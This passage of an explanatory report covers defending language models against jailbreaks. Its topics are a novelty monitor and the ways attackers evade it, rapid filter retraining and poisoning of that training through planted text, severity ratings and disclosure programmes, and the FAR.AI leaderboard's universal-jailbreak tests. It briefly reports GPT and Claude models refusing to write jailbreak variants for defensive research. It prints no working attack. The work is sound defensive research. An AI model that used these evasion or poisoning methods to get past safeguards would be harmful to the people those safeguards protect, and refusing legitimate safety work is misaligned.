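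Qian and colleagues instead set the threshold by running the monitor on practice streams made only from known techniques. For their main test, they chose the lowest threshold that raised an alarm on at most 1% of streams from a single technique and at most 5% of streams that switched from one known technique to another. It was 2.556, which ten prompts would reach if each had a p-value of about 0.08 against every known technique.

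### Switching between two known techniques

When an attacker switches from one known technique to another, the stream changes suddenly, but the defender doesn't need to be alerted. In an invented example with two known techniques, A and B, the threshold is 2.4. A prompt from A gives evidence of 1 against A and 4 against B. A prompt from B gives 4 against A and 1 against B. A prompt from an unknown technique gives 4 against A and 3.5 against B.

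| Last ten prompts | Average evidence against A | Average evidence against B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 from A | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 from A, 4 from B | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 from A, 5 from B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 from A, 6 from B | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 from B | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 from A, 5 unknown | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| 4 from A, 6 unknown | 2.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 3 from A, 7 unknown | 3.1 | 3.65 | 3.1 |
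| 10 unknown | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The monitor takes the minimum score across the known techniques, so the score stays low as long as one of them fits. If it instead raised an alarm whenever the prompts didn't match every known technique, it would do so constantly, since prompts from A never look like B. When the attacker moves from A to B, the score exceeds the threshold only once, in the middle of the change, and this doesn't raise an alarm because the rule requires three in a row. When the attacker moves from A to the unknown technique, the score stays above the threshold from the fifth new prompt onward, so the alarm comes at the seventh.

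This protection doesn't prevent every false alarm. If A and B were less alike, so that each prompt gave evidence of 5 against the other technique, the score during the switch would be 2.6, 3.0 and 2.6 on three successive prompts, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. In one of the study's tests, this kind of switch produced 507 alarms in 10,640 streams, all within 11 prompts of the switch.

Qian and colleagues could have avoided such alarms by taking the minimum for each prompt before averaging. Every prompt in the switch from A to B would then contribute 1, and the score would never rise. But that order also gives a lower score to a new technique that looks a little like A in one prompt and a little like B in the next. In a follow-up test, taking the minimum first detected 40.0% of unseen techniques, compared with 45.2% for the order that Persist-3 uses.

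### What a longer memory adds

Forgetting everything older than 12 prompts has a price. Qian and colleagues compared Persist-3 with a detector they call SR-DKW, which carries its evidence forward from the start of the stream. For each prompt, it takes the largest p-value over the known techniques and adds a margin for errors in the calibration sample. It then uses the result, $\tilde p_t$, to update a running total:

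$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\big(1+\lambda(1-2\tilde p_t)\big),\qquad R_0=0$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much each prompt counts. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the threshold is 70, and every prompt from a new technique has a $\tilde p_t$ of 0.25. Each one multiplies the total by 1.5, and it passes the threshold at the eighth prompt. Persist-3 would never notice. Even without the margin, a p-value of 0.25 gives evidence of only 1.4, and the average of any number of such prompts is still 1.4.

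The researchers tested both detectors with eleven attack techniques and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They withheld one technique at a time and treated it as the new one. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts, and any switch came halfway through. They also tested a version of the cumulative detector without its margin, called SR-RAW.

| | Persist-3 | SR-DKW | SR-RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
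| Unseen techniques detected | 45.8% | 64.8% | 72.0% |
| False alarms in 1,835 streams from one known technique | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Alarms in streams that switch between known techniques | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0% |

Limiting SR-DKW to the last ten prompts reduced its detection rate from 64.8% to 37.7%, so the long memory accounts for much of its advantage. All these rates are imprecise because only eleven techniques could be withheld. The 95% intervals are 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW.

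The zero false-alarm counts also call for some caution. When the researchers divided the same prompts differently and reset the threshold by the same rule, Persist-3 raised 10 false alarms in 2,425 shorter streams, or 0.4%. They describe the original tests as exploratory because they designed them after seeing earlier results on unseen techniques.

A long memory causes more false alarms when a stream runs longer than the developers planned. In the follow-up test, the researchers set thresholds to limit false alarms to 0.5% and kept them fixed while the streams grew from 40 prompts to 1,000. False alarms rose from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3 and from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW. An operator who can't predict the length of a stream might therefore prefer Persist-3 even though it detects less.

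### Why near neighbours escape

Persist-3's detection rate varied greatly between techniques, and one number accounts for most of the variation. For a new technique $Q$, take the average evidence $\mu_k(Q)$ against each known technique, find the smallest, and subtract the threshold:

$$\Delta_*(Q)=\min_k\,\mu_k(Q)-\tau$$

Across the eleven withheld techniques, the detection rate correlated with the margin by which each one differed from its nearest known neighbour. The correlation was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

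The average distance from known techniques can be misleading. Suppose a new technique gives evidence of 5 against each of seven known techniques and 2 against the eighth. The average is over 4.6, well above the threshold, but the eighth technique fits the prompts well enough to keep the score at about 2, so Persist-3 will usually miss the new technique. Adding known techniques to the file can therefore make some new ones harder to detect, because a new technique is then more likely to have a close neighbour.

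The 0.98 is a weaker test of the theory than it looks. The researchers calculated the margin from the same p-values and threshold that the detector uses, so a strong relationship was to be expected, and they call it an association, not independent confirmation. A defender also can't calculate the margin for a technique that nobody has seen yet. The result does show that the misses follow a pattern. A defender can expect Persist-3 to catch techniques that affect the model in an unfamiliar way and to miss variations on old ones. A filter trained on the old techniques might catch many of those variations, which would make the misses less serious, but the researchers didn't measure this.

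The theory also guarantees detection if the window is long enough, but a window of ten prompts is too short for the guarantee to be useful. With eight known techniques, 199 calibration prompts for each and a margin of 1, the formula requires a window of about 77 prompts to guarantee a 90% chance of an alarm at a given moment. Halving the margin would quadruple that number. In practice the detector does better than this worst case.

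### Adding the monitor to a filter

An alarm doesn't identify which prompts are dangerous, so the operator has to decide what to do with the whole stream. Qian and colleagues assumed that every prompt from the alarm onwards would go to a stricter review, while an existing filter continued to check each prompt. They tried this with the detector by Zhang and colleagues, which tracks a prompt's activations through the model's layers, and with Prompt Guard 2, a ready-made text classifier.

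| | Successful attacks blocked | Extra prompts sent to review | Extra attacks blocked per 100 extra reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' detector alone | 39.7% | | |
| With Persist-3 | 47.1% | 8.0% | 7.3 |
| With SR-DKW | 49.7% | 10.9% | 7.7 |
| Prompt Guard 2 alone | 30.4% | | |
| With Persist-3 | 37.4% | 12.1% | 5.3 |
| With SR-DKW | 40.0% | 16.1% | 5.8 |

The gains range from 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points. Some gain was almost certain, since an additional reason to review a prompt can only increase the number blocked. The last column is more informative when compared with the streams as a whole, in which 1,729 of the 29,200 prompts (5.9%) had originally succeeded against the model. The proportion of successful attacks among the extra reviews was not much higher than that. Picking prompts at random would have found successful attacks at a similar rate, although the filter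 would already have blocked some of them.

That is less damning than it sounds, because Persist-3 is meant to notice new techniques, not to predict which prompts will succeed. But it means the table can't show that novelty is a better trigger for review than another that raises the same number of alarms. The researchers tried a version that averaged each filter's own risk score over ten prompts, and it blocked no additional attacks. However, they had set stricter alarm limits for that version, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison is still needed.

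The test also replayed recorded prompts, so attackers could not respond to being blocked. It used only one model, Llama-2-7B, which is small and several generations old. The researchers counted an attack as blocked if it went to review, which assumes that the review never fails.

### Ordinary traffic and fast switching

The most serious limit is that every prompt in these streams was an attack prompt, so the study's false-alarm rates don't measure how often ordinary users would trigger false alarms. Questions about gardening don't come from a known attack technique, so Persist-3 would probably treat a run of them as a new technique.

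A separate method therefore has to pick out the attacks first. An ordinary filter is a poor choice because it may miss prompts that use a new technique. Active monitoring selects prompts by their effect and could in principle supply the stream of attacks, but neither study tested that combination.

Leong tested a different monitor that doesn't need a stream of attacks. It compares a safety classifier's last 100 scores with a stored sample of earlier scores and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. In an artificial test, it detected 86.8% of the changes, after about 40 prompts on average. But the changed streams consisted mostly of harmful prompts and the stored sample of harmless ones, so an alarm may only mean that there are more attacks, not that they are new or that the classifier has become less accurate. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms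 became 5.4 times as common unless the operator reset the threshold using similar traffic. The monitor would also miss the technique a defender most needs to find, one that gets the same scores as harmless prompts, because it would leave the distribution unchanged.

Persist-3 also relies on attackers staying with one technique for a while. In tests, 61% of streams set off a false alarm when they alternated between known techniques every five prompts, compared with 2.7% when they changed every 40 prompts. A busy service that put all its attackers into one stream would create this kind of mixture. Separate streams for each account would help, but the monitor could then find nothing until an account had sent several attack prompts.

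Fast switching can hide a new technique as well. In tests that alternated an unseen technique with known ones, Persist-3 detected 45% of the unseen technique's turns when each turn lasted 12 prompts, but only 8% when each lasted three, because the familiar prompts kept lowering the average. It still raised at least one alarm during an unseen turn in 61% of the fast-switching streams. An attacker who hides this way also has to keep sending known attacks, which an ordinary filter has the best chance of catching.

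## Updating filters after a new technique appears

An alarm like Persist-3's is only useful if somebody finds out what the attackers are doing and changes the filter. Suppose a reader discovers a new kind of riddle that gets a newspaper's crossword bot to reveal the solution, and emails the newspaper. Its staff have to confirm the report, decide how urgent it is, produce more examples, retrain the filter, check that it hasn't started blocking harmless messages, and release it. A company that guards a large model follows much the same steps.

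### Confirming the report

Some jailbreak reports turn out to be wrong. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic, reviewing its own product, concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

A developer who can't reproduce a jailbreak in a few attempts shouldn't dismiss it, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A jailbreak that works one time in five will fail five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx33\%$). After 20 attempts, the chance of missing it is about 1%.

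The developer also has to find out which layer failed. New training examples may help if a classifier processed the exchange but didn't flag it, but not if a software bug kept the exchange from reaching the classifier, which Cunningham and colleagues found can happen.

### Deciding what to fix first

0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, receives hundreds of submissions a month and ranks them with its own scoring system. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when nobody can ever fully solve a security problem, organisations need a standard way to describe severity to set priorities. CVSS is the software industry's system for scoring flaws in ordinary programs.

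In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a first version of a similar system for jailbreaks. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so it can't rank a chemical weapons jailbreak. Raters give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

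| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Offers nothing beyond existing models and tools | Gives about the same attack capability as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
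| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, privileged access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Adding them gives an overall rating from low to critical, but capability gain also acts as a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Without the ceiling, a well-known jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new could score 0 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and outrank one that unlocks nearly everything the model can do but is hard to find and use, which could score 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8. A developer should still address a jailbreak with a capability gain of zero, but its usual policies and security practices should be enough.

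Capability gain is relative to existing tools, so the same jailbreak's rating can fall over time. Anthropic published a similar draft in July 2026 that illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so a jailbreak that led a model to find it then would have been severe. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today.

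In a hypothetical case, a tester finds a jailbreak that gets a model to attack one company's hotel-booking software noticeably faster than existing tools can. A rater might give it 2 for capability gain and 1 for scope, since it works on several of the company's products but nothing else. Deployment might get 1 because an experienced user has to correct the model repeatedly. Discovery also gets 1 because the tester needed a month of specialist work to find the jailbreak and has told only the developer. The total is 5 out of 12.

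Then somebody posts the technique online, along with a program that automates it. The deployment and discovery scores both rise to 3, and the total rises to 9, although the jailbreak can't do anything new. A year later, a free model without safeguards can carry out the same attack. The capability gain score falls to zero and the jailbreak is no longer a priority, even though the hotels are in more danger than ever. The framework measures how much a jailbreak adds to the danger, which suits a developer deciding what to repair next but is a poor guide to how much danger the hotels face overall.

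This also makes each developer's ratings depend on its competitors. Safeguards vary widely. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the attacks that broke two frontier models produced no reliable jailbreaks for two others. If a poorly guarded model is as capable as a well-guarded one, a new jailbreak for the well-guarded model adds little to what attackers can already do, and its developer could cite the competitor's weak safeguards as a reason to delay a repair.

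The Forum plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026, according to Kumari. It advises against relying on the ratings before then. Anthropic's draft lets raters raise a score when no quick repair exists but never lets them lower it below the calculated level, a rule worth keeping in any final version.

### Turning one example into a thousand

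One confirmed example of a new jailbreak isn't enough to train a filter. A classifier trained on only that example may learn its wording rather than the technique.

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed watching for new jailbreaks and learning to block a whole class of them from a handful of examples. They had seen attackers publicly break even strong defences within hours of release, and doubted that anyone could build a filter that would withstand every attack.

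The central step is to have a language model write variants of the observed jailbreak. The model receives the jailbreak and a different harmful request, summarises the strategy, and then writes a new jailbreak in the same style for the new request. The researchers made 1,000 such attempts for each strategy, spread evenly over many harmful requests. For the newspaper, this would mean a thousand riddles about different clues and puzzles, all using the same trick.

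Peng and colleagues tested five defences that learn from these variants. The tests covered six published jailbreak strategies and three models, each guarded by Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter. The defences could learn from as little as one successful example per strategy. The researchers then tested them on new attacks that used the same strategies, and on unseen altered versions, such as the same approach with an extra layer of disguise. The harmful requests in the tests were also new.

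| Defence | What the developer changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned filter | Trains the filter further on the variants | Best against both familiar and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | Has a language model write patterns that match the attacks | Strong against familiar attacks, much weaker against altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker against altered attacks |
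| Filter with examples | Shows the filter the five known attacks most like the new prompt | Lost less against altered attacks than the previous two |
| Defensive text | Adds text to the user's prompt to neutralise the attack | Sometimes did better against altered attacks than familiar ones |

With one example per strategy, fine-tuning the filter cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks like those it had seen, and by more than 15 on the altered ones. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that would have worked before, about 4 of the familiar attacks and 64 of the altered ones still did.

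Fine-tuning seems to have worked best because it gained the most from the variants. Without any, attacks on the fine-tuned filter succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over the familiar and altered versions. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants per strategy, that fell to about 1.3%. The same increase only halved the success rate against text patterns and the embedding classifier. Defensive text started out better than fine-tuning but hardly improved. It makes sense that fine-tuning gained more than text patterns, since a pattern can match only the surface of a prompt, while fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned a good deal about language and harm. Using the strongest model to write variants instead of the weakest also cut attack success against the fine-tuned filter by about 40%, though the improvement wasn't steady across models.

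Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before, and refusals of ordinary prompts rose only slightly, so the improvement didn't come from blocking more of everything. They caution that the filter's training included conversations from WildChat, the collection they used to measure refusals, which may partly explain why the increase was so small.

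That measurement has a larger problem. The harmless examples were ordinary conversations, which would seldom contain the disguise that the thousand variants share, so the filter may learn to recognise the disguise instead of the harm. It could then block a reader who sends the crossword bot a harmless riddle, and a test on ordinary conversations would hardly show these errors. A second batch of variants that puts harmless requests in the same disguise should reduce this problem.

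The test also does not show how long a repair lasts, because the researchers prepared the altered attacks in advance and nobody revised them after seeing the updated filter.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted this method in its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections for models that might help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also reports that OpenAI has proposed similar methods that use AI agents. Huang and colleagues found that GPT and Claude models refused to write the variants, so they used Gemini, which has adjustable safety settings.

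### Vetting the examples

Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows a developer learns from reported jailbreaks can corrupt the filter's training by planting text in a jailbreak. They tested two remedies.

The first is to have a language model inspect every report before anyone generates variants from it. In their test, the inspector missed 10.3% of tampered reports and wrongly flagged 3.8% of genuine ones. It did poorly at removing only the planted text. Of the tampered reports it caught, it deleted 35% entirely and left traces of the planted text in 56%. It is probably better to set the whole report aside for a person to read. If tampering is rare, most flagged reports will be genuine, and discarding one could lose the only example of a new technique. A few hundred reports a month is few enough to check by hand, unlike the flags from ordinary traffic.

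The other remedy is to write the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions inside the text it is processing. Huang and colleagues tried this with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model. The tampering had led the finished filter to block 98% of harmless questions about professional law when an ordinary model wrote the variants, but this fell to 0% with SecAlign. The test covered one subject and used attacks the researchers had written in advance, and they expect an attacker who adapts to do better. They also suspect that a specialised model would write worse variants. Peng and colleagues' 40% gives some idea of how much that might matter.

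Developers can also limit how many training examples are based on any one report. If variants of a single report make up 1,000 of the 6,000 examples in a training set, a stranger has provided the template for a sixth of the data. A cap of 50 variants per report would bring that below 1%. But fine-tuning works so well partly because it uses so many variants, so a strict cap would weaken the repair. A reasonable compromise is to raise the cap once several unconnected people have reported the same technique, or once the developer's own staff have written an example of it. A cap alone isn't enough, because Huang and colleagues did serious damage with only 1% of the training data.

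Developers should test an updated filter before release, and they need to check more than its overall false-positive rate. If questions about contract law make up 0.1% of traffic and the new filter blocks all of them, the overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which looks tolerable. Developers should therefore run the old and new filters on the same harmless prompts and compare the results by subject, by format and by the names of companies and products mentioned. A sudden jump in one group needs an explanation even if the average is fine. Developers should also rerun old attacks, because training on the latest technique could make the filter worse at catching an earlier one.

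### Hours of computing, weeks of checking

Generating a thousand variants and fine-tuning a small filter probably take only hours, while the steps that need people take longer. Farzam and colleagues refitted their detector in a few hours.

Anthropic spent several weeks repairing Fable 5's biology classifier, which was blocking too much. It rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests. A developer who changes the rules after a new jailbreak has to do much the same work, although this repair dealt with false alarms. When Anthropic repaired Fable 5's cybersecurity filter, about three weeks passed between Amazon's report and the model's return on July 1, the date given in Infosecurity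 Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That period also included negotiations with the government, so it doesn't show how long the technical work took.

Anthropic deliberately made the biology classifier too broad because, it says, perfecting it first would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. A developer facing an urgent jailbreak can likewise deploy a crude block immediately and replace it with a more precise one later. Until then, users will have harmless requests refused. The crossword bot could refuse every riddle for a week without much harm, but blocking all biology questions for that long would be a serious loss to students and researchers.

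Piet and colleagues tested retraining a filter every week on its own labels. This avoids most of the human work but is unlikely to help with a technique the filter can't recognise at all.

### Who hears about it

A universal jailbreak may work on two companies' models, and a fix by one company doesn't protect the other's users. Whether the other company learns of the jailbreak depends largely on the terms under which the finder reported it.

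OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to AI Frontiers, researchers have to apply, and those accepted sign a confidentiality agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even jailbreaks that have been fixed outside the programme without permission. It isn't clear whether they may warn another developer. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 doesn't pay, but it is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

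Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, so a researcher who finds one may have nobody to tell. Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The article suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from acknowledging reports, because a written record of a danger could later be used to prove negligence. Both writers work in AI safety research and have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they have first-hand experience of the difficulties but also a stake in better terms for researchers.

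Publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed gives it to attackers too, so some secrecy is necessary. Software security settled on a compromise decades ago, in which the finder waits a few months before publishing but can privately warn everyone affected. AI Frontiers proposes an independent clearinghouse to manage this process for jailbreaks. It would grade reports, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated software fixes in this way since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, though it will work only if developers cooperate.

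Developers may need less than a few months to respond to a new jailbreak. Software companies often have to wait for customers to install a repair, but a developer that runs its own model can update the filter for everyone at once. If people have already downloaded the model, its developer can't force them to install a new filter.

The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged for its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to share information about jailbreaks. AI Frontiers recommends that they use this arrangement heavily and disclose how much they use it. Sharing training examples would help companies update their filters faster, because each one would not have to find the technique itself. But a tampered example could corrupt several filters instead of one, so the companies that receive the examples would need to vet them again.

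### The endless patching objection

According to AI Frontiers, Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This reasoning implies that fixing jailbreaks one report at a time achieves little. AI Frontiers replies that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

Peng and colleagues' results partly support that reply. A good repair covers many variations on a technique, including some that nobody has tried yet. But Peng and colleagues tested only six strategies, and attackers can combine known techniques in far more ways than that, so a developer who repairs each combination as it appears shouldn't expect to finish.

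Updating filters can still be worthwhile if it shortens the time that each technique stays usable. As an invented example, suppose attackers find a new technique every 60 days, the developer needs 20 days to notice and repair each one, and every repair holds. Attackers then have a working technique a third of the time. If the developer needs only two days, they have one about 3% of the time. If attackers find a new technique every ten days and repairs still take 20, about two are usable at any moment. Faster retraining makes little difference if most of the 20 days pass before anyone notices the attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, by checking the answer with a method too slow or expensive to use before the user sees it.

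They also say that rapid response may not be enough where a single answer can do great harm. The attacker already has that answer by the time the developer starts on a repair. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs to use the model for a long time. The GTG-1002 spies needed thousands of requests, so a repair halfway through such a campaign could still protect many of the intended victims.

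## Testing filters against attackers who adapt

To find out how long a repair like Peng and colleagues' will last, a developer needs to test the updated filter against attackers who can learn from what it blocks and change their approach.

### The trouble with a fixed attack set

Suppose the newspaper has recorded 1,000 attempts to get its crossword solution, 100 with each of ten techniques. It trains a filter on 800 of them, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 200. The filter catches 98%, which shows that it recognises new messages that use any of these ten techniques. But the test includes no other techniques, so the score doesn't show how many attempts the filter would catch if they used a new one.

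Fixed sets of attacks also become easier to block as they circulate. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected public jailbreaks to work less well when copied word for word, because developers patch widely circulated attacks. A model can therefore do well on a public set because its developer has blocked those prompts. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had defeated published defences whose designers had claimed strong results.

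### Four test designs

The newspaper could test its filter in four ways. In this invented example, the filter catches 98% of attempts that use a technique it was trained on. When the newspaper leaves one of the ten techniques out of training, the filter catches 90% of attempts that use it for the eight techniques that resemble others in the set, and 30% for the other two.

| Design | Result | What it can show |
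|---|---|---|
| Split the attempts at random | 98% | Whether the filter recognises new examples of known techniques |
| Withhold one whole technique at a time | 78% on average, 30% at worst | How well the filter copes with techniques absent from its training |
| Train on earlier attempts, test on later ones | 94.6% | How quickly the filter goes out of date in real traffic |
| Pay people to attack the filter and let them see its responses | Hours or attempts until someone succeeds | How hard the filter is to beat for people who learn from failure |

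Withholding whole techniques is the most direct of the three automatic tests of novelty, and Qian and colleagues tested their monitor this way. The worst result is more useful than the average, because an attacker who finds one of the two weak spots can exploit only that one. For the same reason, a benchmark should report its results by technique. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports results by attack category as well as by type of harm.

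However, the researchers have to decide what counts as a separate technique. If they withhold one kind of role-play but train on three others, the test is much easier than it looks. Many filters are also built on a language model trained on a large part of the internet, which may include descriptions of the withheld technique.

The 94.6% in the table is the overall score if a new technique makes up 5% of the next month's attacks and the filter catches 30% of the attempts that use it. Testing by date gives a realistic mix of old and new attacks, as in Piet and colleagues' ten months of jailbreaks. But because most of the attacks are old, the overall score drops by only 3.4 points even though the filter misses 70% of the attempts that use the new technique. The test also covers only what attackers did at the time, when they may have had no reason to try anything harder.

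Only the last design includes attackers who respond to the filter being tested. If a filter catches 98% of attempts, someone who makes repeated independent attempts will probably get one past it within 35 tries, even without learning anything. Attackers who learn from their attempts get through faster. Models also ranked very differently in Cisco's conversation tests, where the attacker could react to each reply, than in its single-prompt tests.

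Human testing is expensive and hard to repeat, and its result depends on the testers' skill, rewards and time. For example, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's production filter, but different testers or rules might have produced a different result. Outsiders who run their own tests also take a legal risk because, according to AI Frontiers, trying to get harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the usual protections for security researchers may not clearly apply.

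### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, compared four leading models using a large fixed set of attacks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and adapted them so that they weren't copies of prompts developers might already have blocked. Twenty-three of the techniques carry the harmful request, and the rest strengthen, disguise or follow up on it. The techniques can form more than 100 million valid combinations.

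The researchers tried 1,500 combinations on each model. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. Both sets were spread roughly evenly over the 23 main techniques. The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests each: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half of the requests were technical questions with no innocent use, and half stated a harmful purpose openly.

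Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for a domain if at least four succeeded.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 different requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. They ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests, and called a combination universal for a domain if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

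| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Each total counts a combination once if it was universal in at least one domain. The expert's combinations did far better than random ones. On Grok, for example, 77% of the expert's were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert's combinations mostly worked in the domains where random ones also did best, so the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. The expert did not tailor the combinations to any model, which would probably have raised the totals further.

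Progress in one domain didn't always carry over to others. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The totals are probably too low because of how the researchers graded the answers. A language model scored each answer for compliance, relevance and harmful detail, and an answer counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. When people checked 600 answers, this method had wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures but missed 23.6% of the successes. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail to qualify.

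In biology the grader missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would average 67%. The ten found on Grok 4.3 show that a biology jailbreak could still pass, but the lack of any on Grok 4.5 and Gemini may be partly due to the grader. The checks can't show how many successes the grader missed on better-defended models, because people found no successful jailbreaks among the 200 sampled answers from two earlier Claude and GPT models. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors don't change the ranking, which seems right given the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none.

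### Two ways to price a jailbreak

Each cost in the table is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The search on Grok found 63 at an average of $58 each, so it cost about $3,650 in total. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the average for Grok's cyber domain alone was $24.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and 63 slight variations on one idea don't make a jailbreak 63 times as easy to find. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled an attacker who tests combinations one at a time. This attacker tries each on eight requests, runs the promising ones on about 100 to check that they are reliable, and stops at the first that passes. The estimated cost is higher if many of the successes are near-duplicates. The estimate for Grok's cyber domain is $206, more than eight times the simple average. Excluding biology,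 the estimates range from $102 to $206 for Grok's domains and from $307 to $581 for Gemini's.

Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools and pays only for using the model. They leave out the work of building the tools and the loss of any accounts the developer closes. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts because it stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

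### What no successes in 1,500 attempts means

The zeros for Claude and GPT put a limit on how common universal jailbreaks can be among these combinations. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of being one. The chance of finding none in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give this result at least 5% of the time is the solution to

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

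This is the rule of three. With 1,500 attempts, the upper limit is 3/1,500, or 0.2%.

The attempts weren't fully independent, because they reused the same 67 techniques. If a model's defence against each of the 23 main techniques either always held or always failed, the researchers would in effect have made 23 attempts, and the limit would be about 12%. The true limit is presumably between that and the figure for fully independent attempts. The 500 expert combinations also weren't a random sample. The random 1,000 alone give a limit of 0.3%, or 300,000 of the 100 million combinations, so the test can't rule out hundreds of thousands of universal jailbreaks even among combinations of these techniques.

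FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 uses the same rule. It is the average cost of a search if universal jailbreaks were as common as the limit allows, so more failed attempts would have raised it. Some attackers would also spend less than the average. If 0.2% of combinations were universal jailbreaks, an attacker who tried 100 at random would have an 18% chance of finding one.

The calculation doesn't apply to techniques outside the test. It treats each attempt as a draw from one collection of attacks, and 1,500 draws from that collection give no information about another. Timm and colleagues left out every method that repeatedly queries a model and adapts to its responses, including Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because such methods cost much more to run. They say that a model that passes their test isn't necessarily secure.

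None of the 1,500 combinations FAR.AI tested was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK's AI Security Institute repeatedly found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. Adaptation is one reason for the difference, and another is that the institute could read the safety reasoner's reasoning.

### How long a government red team needs

The institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies said the red team he leads looks for a method that consistently gets accurate, harmful information from a model throughout a task that needs many exchanges. His team had succeeded against every leading model it tested.

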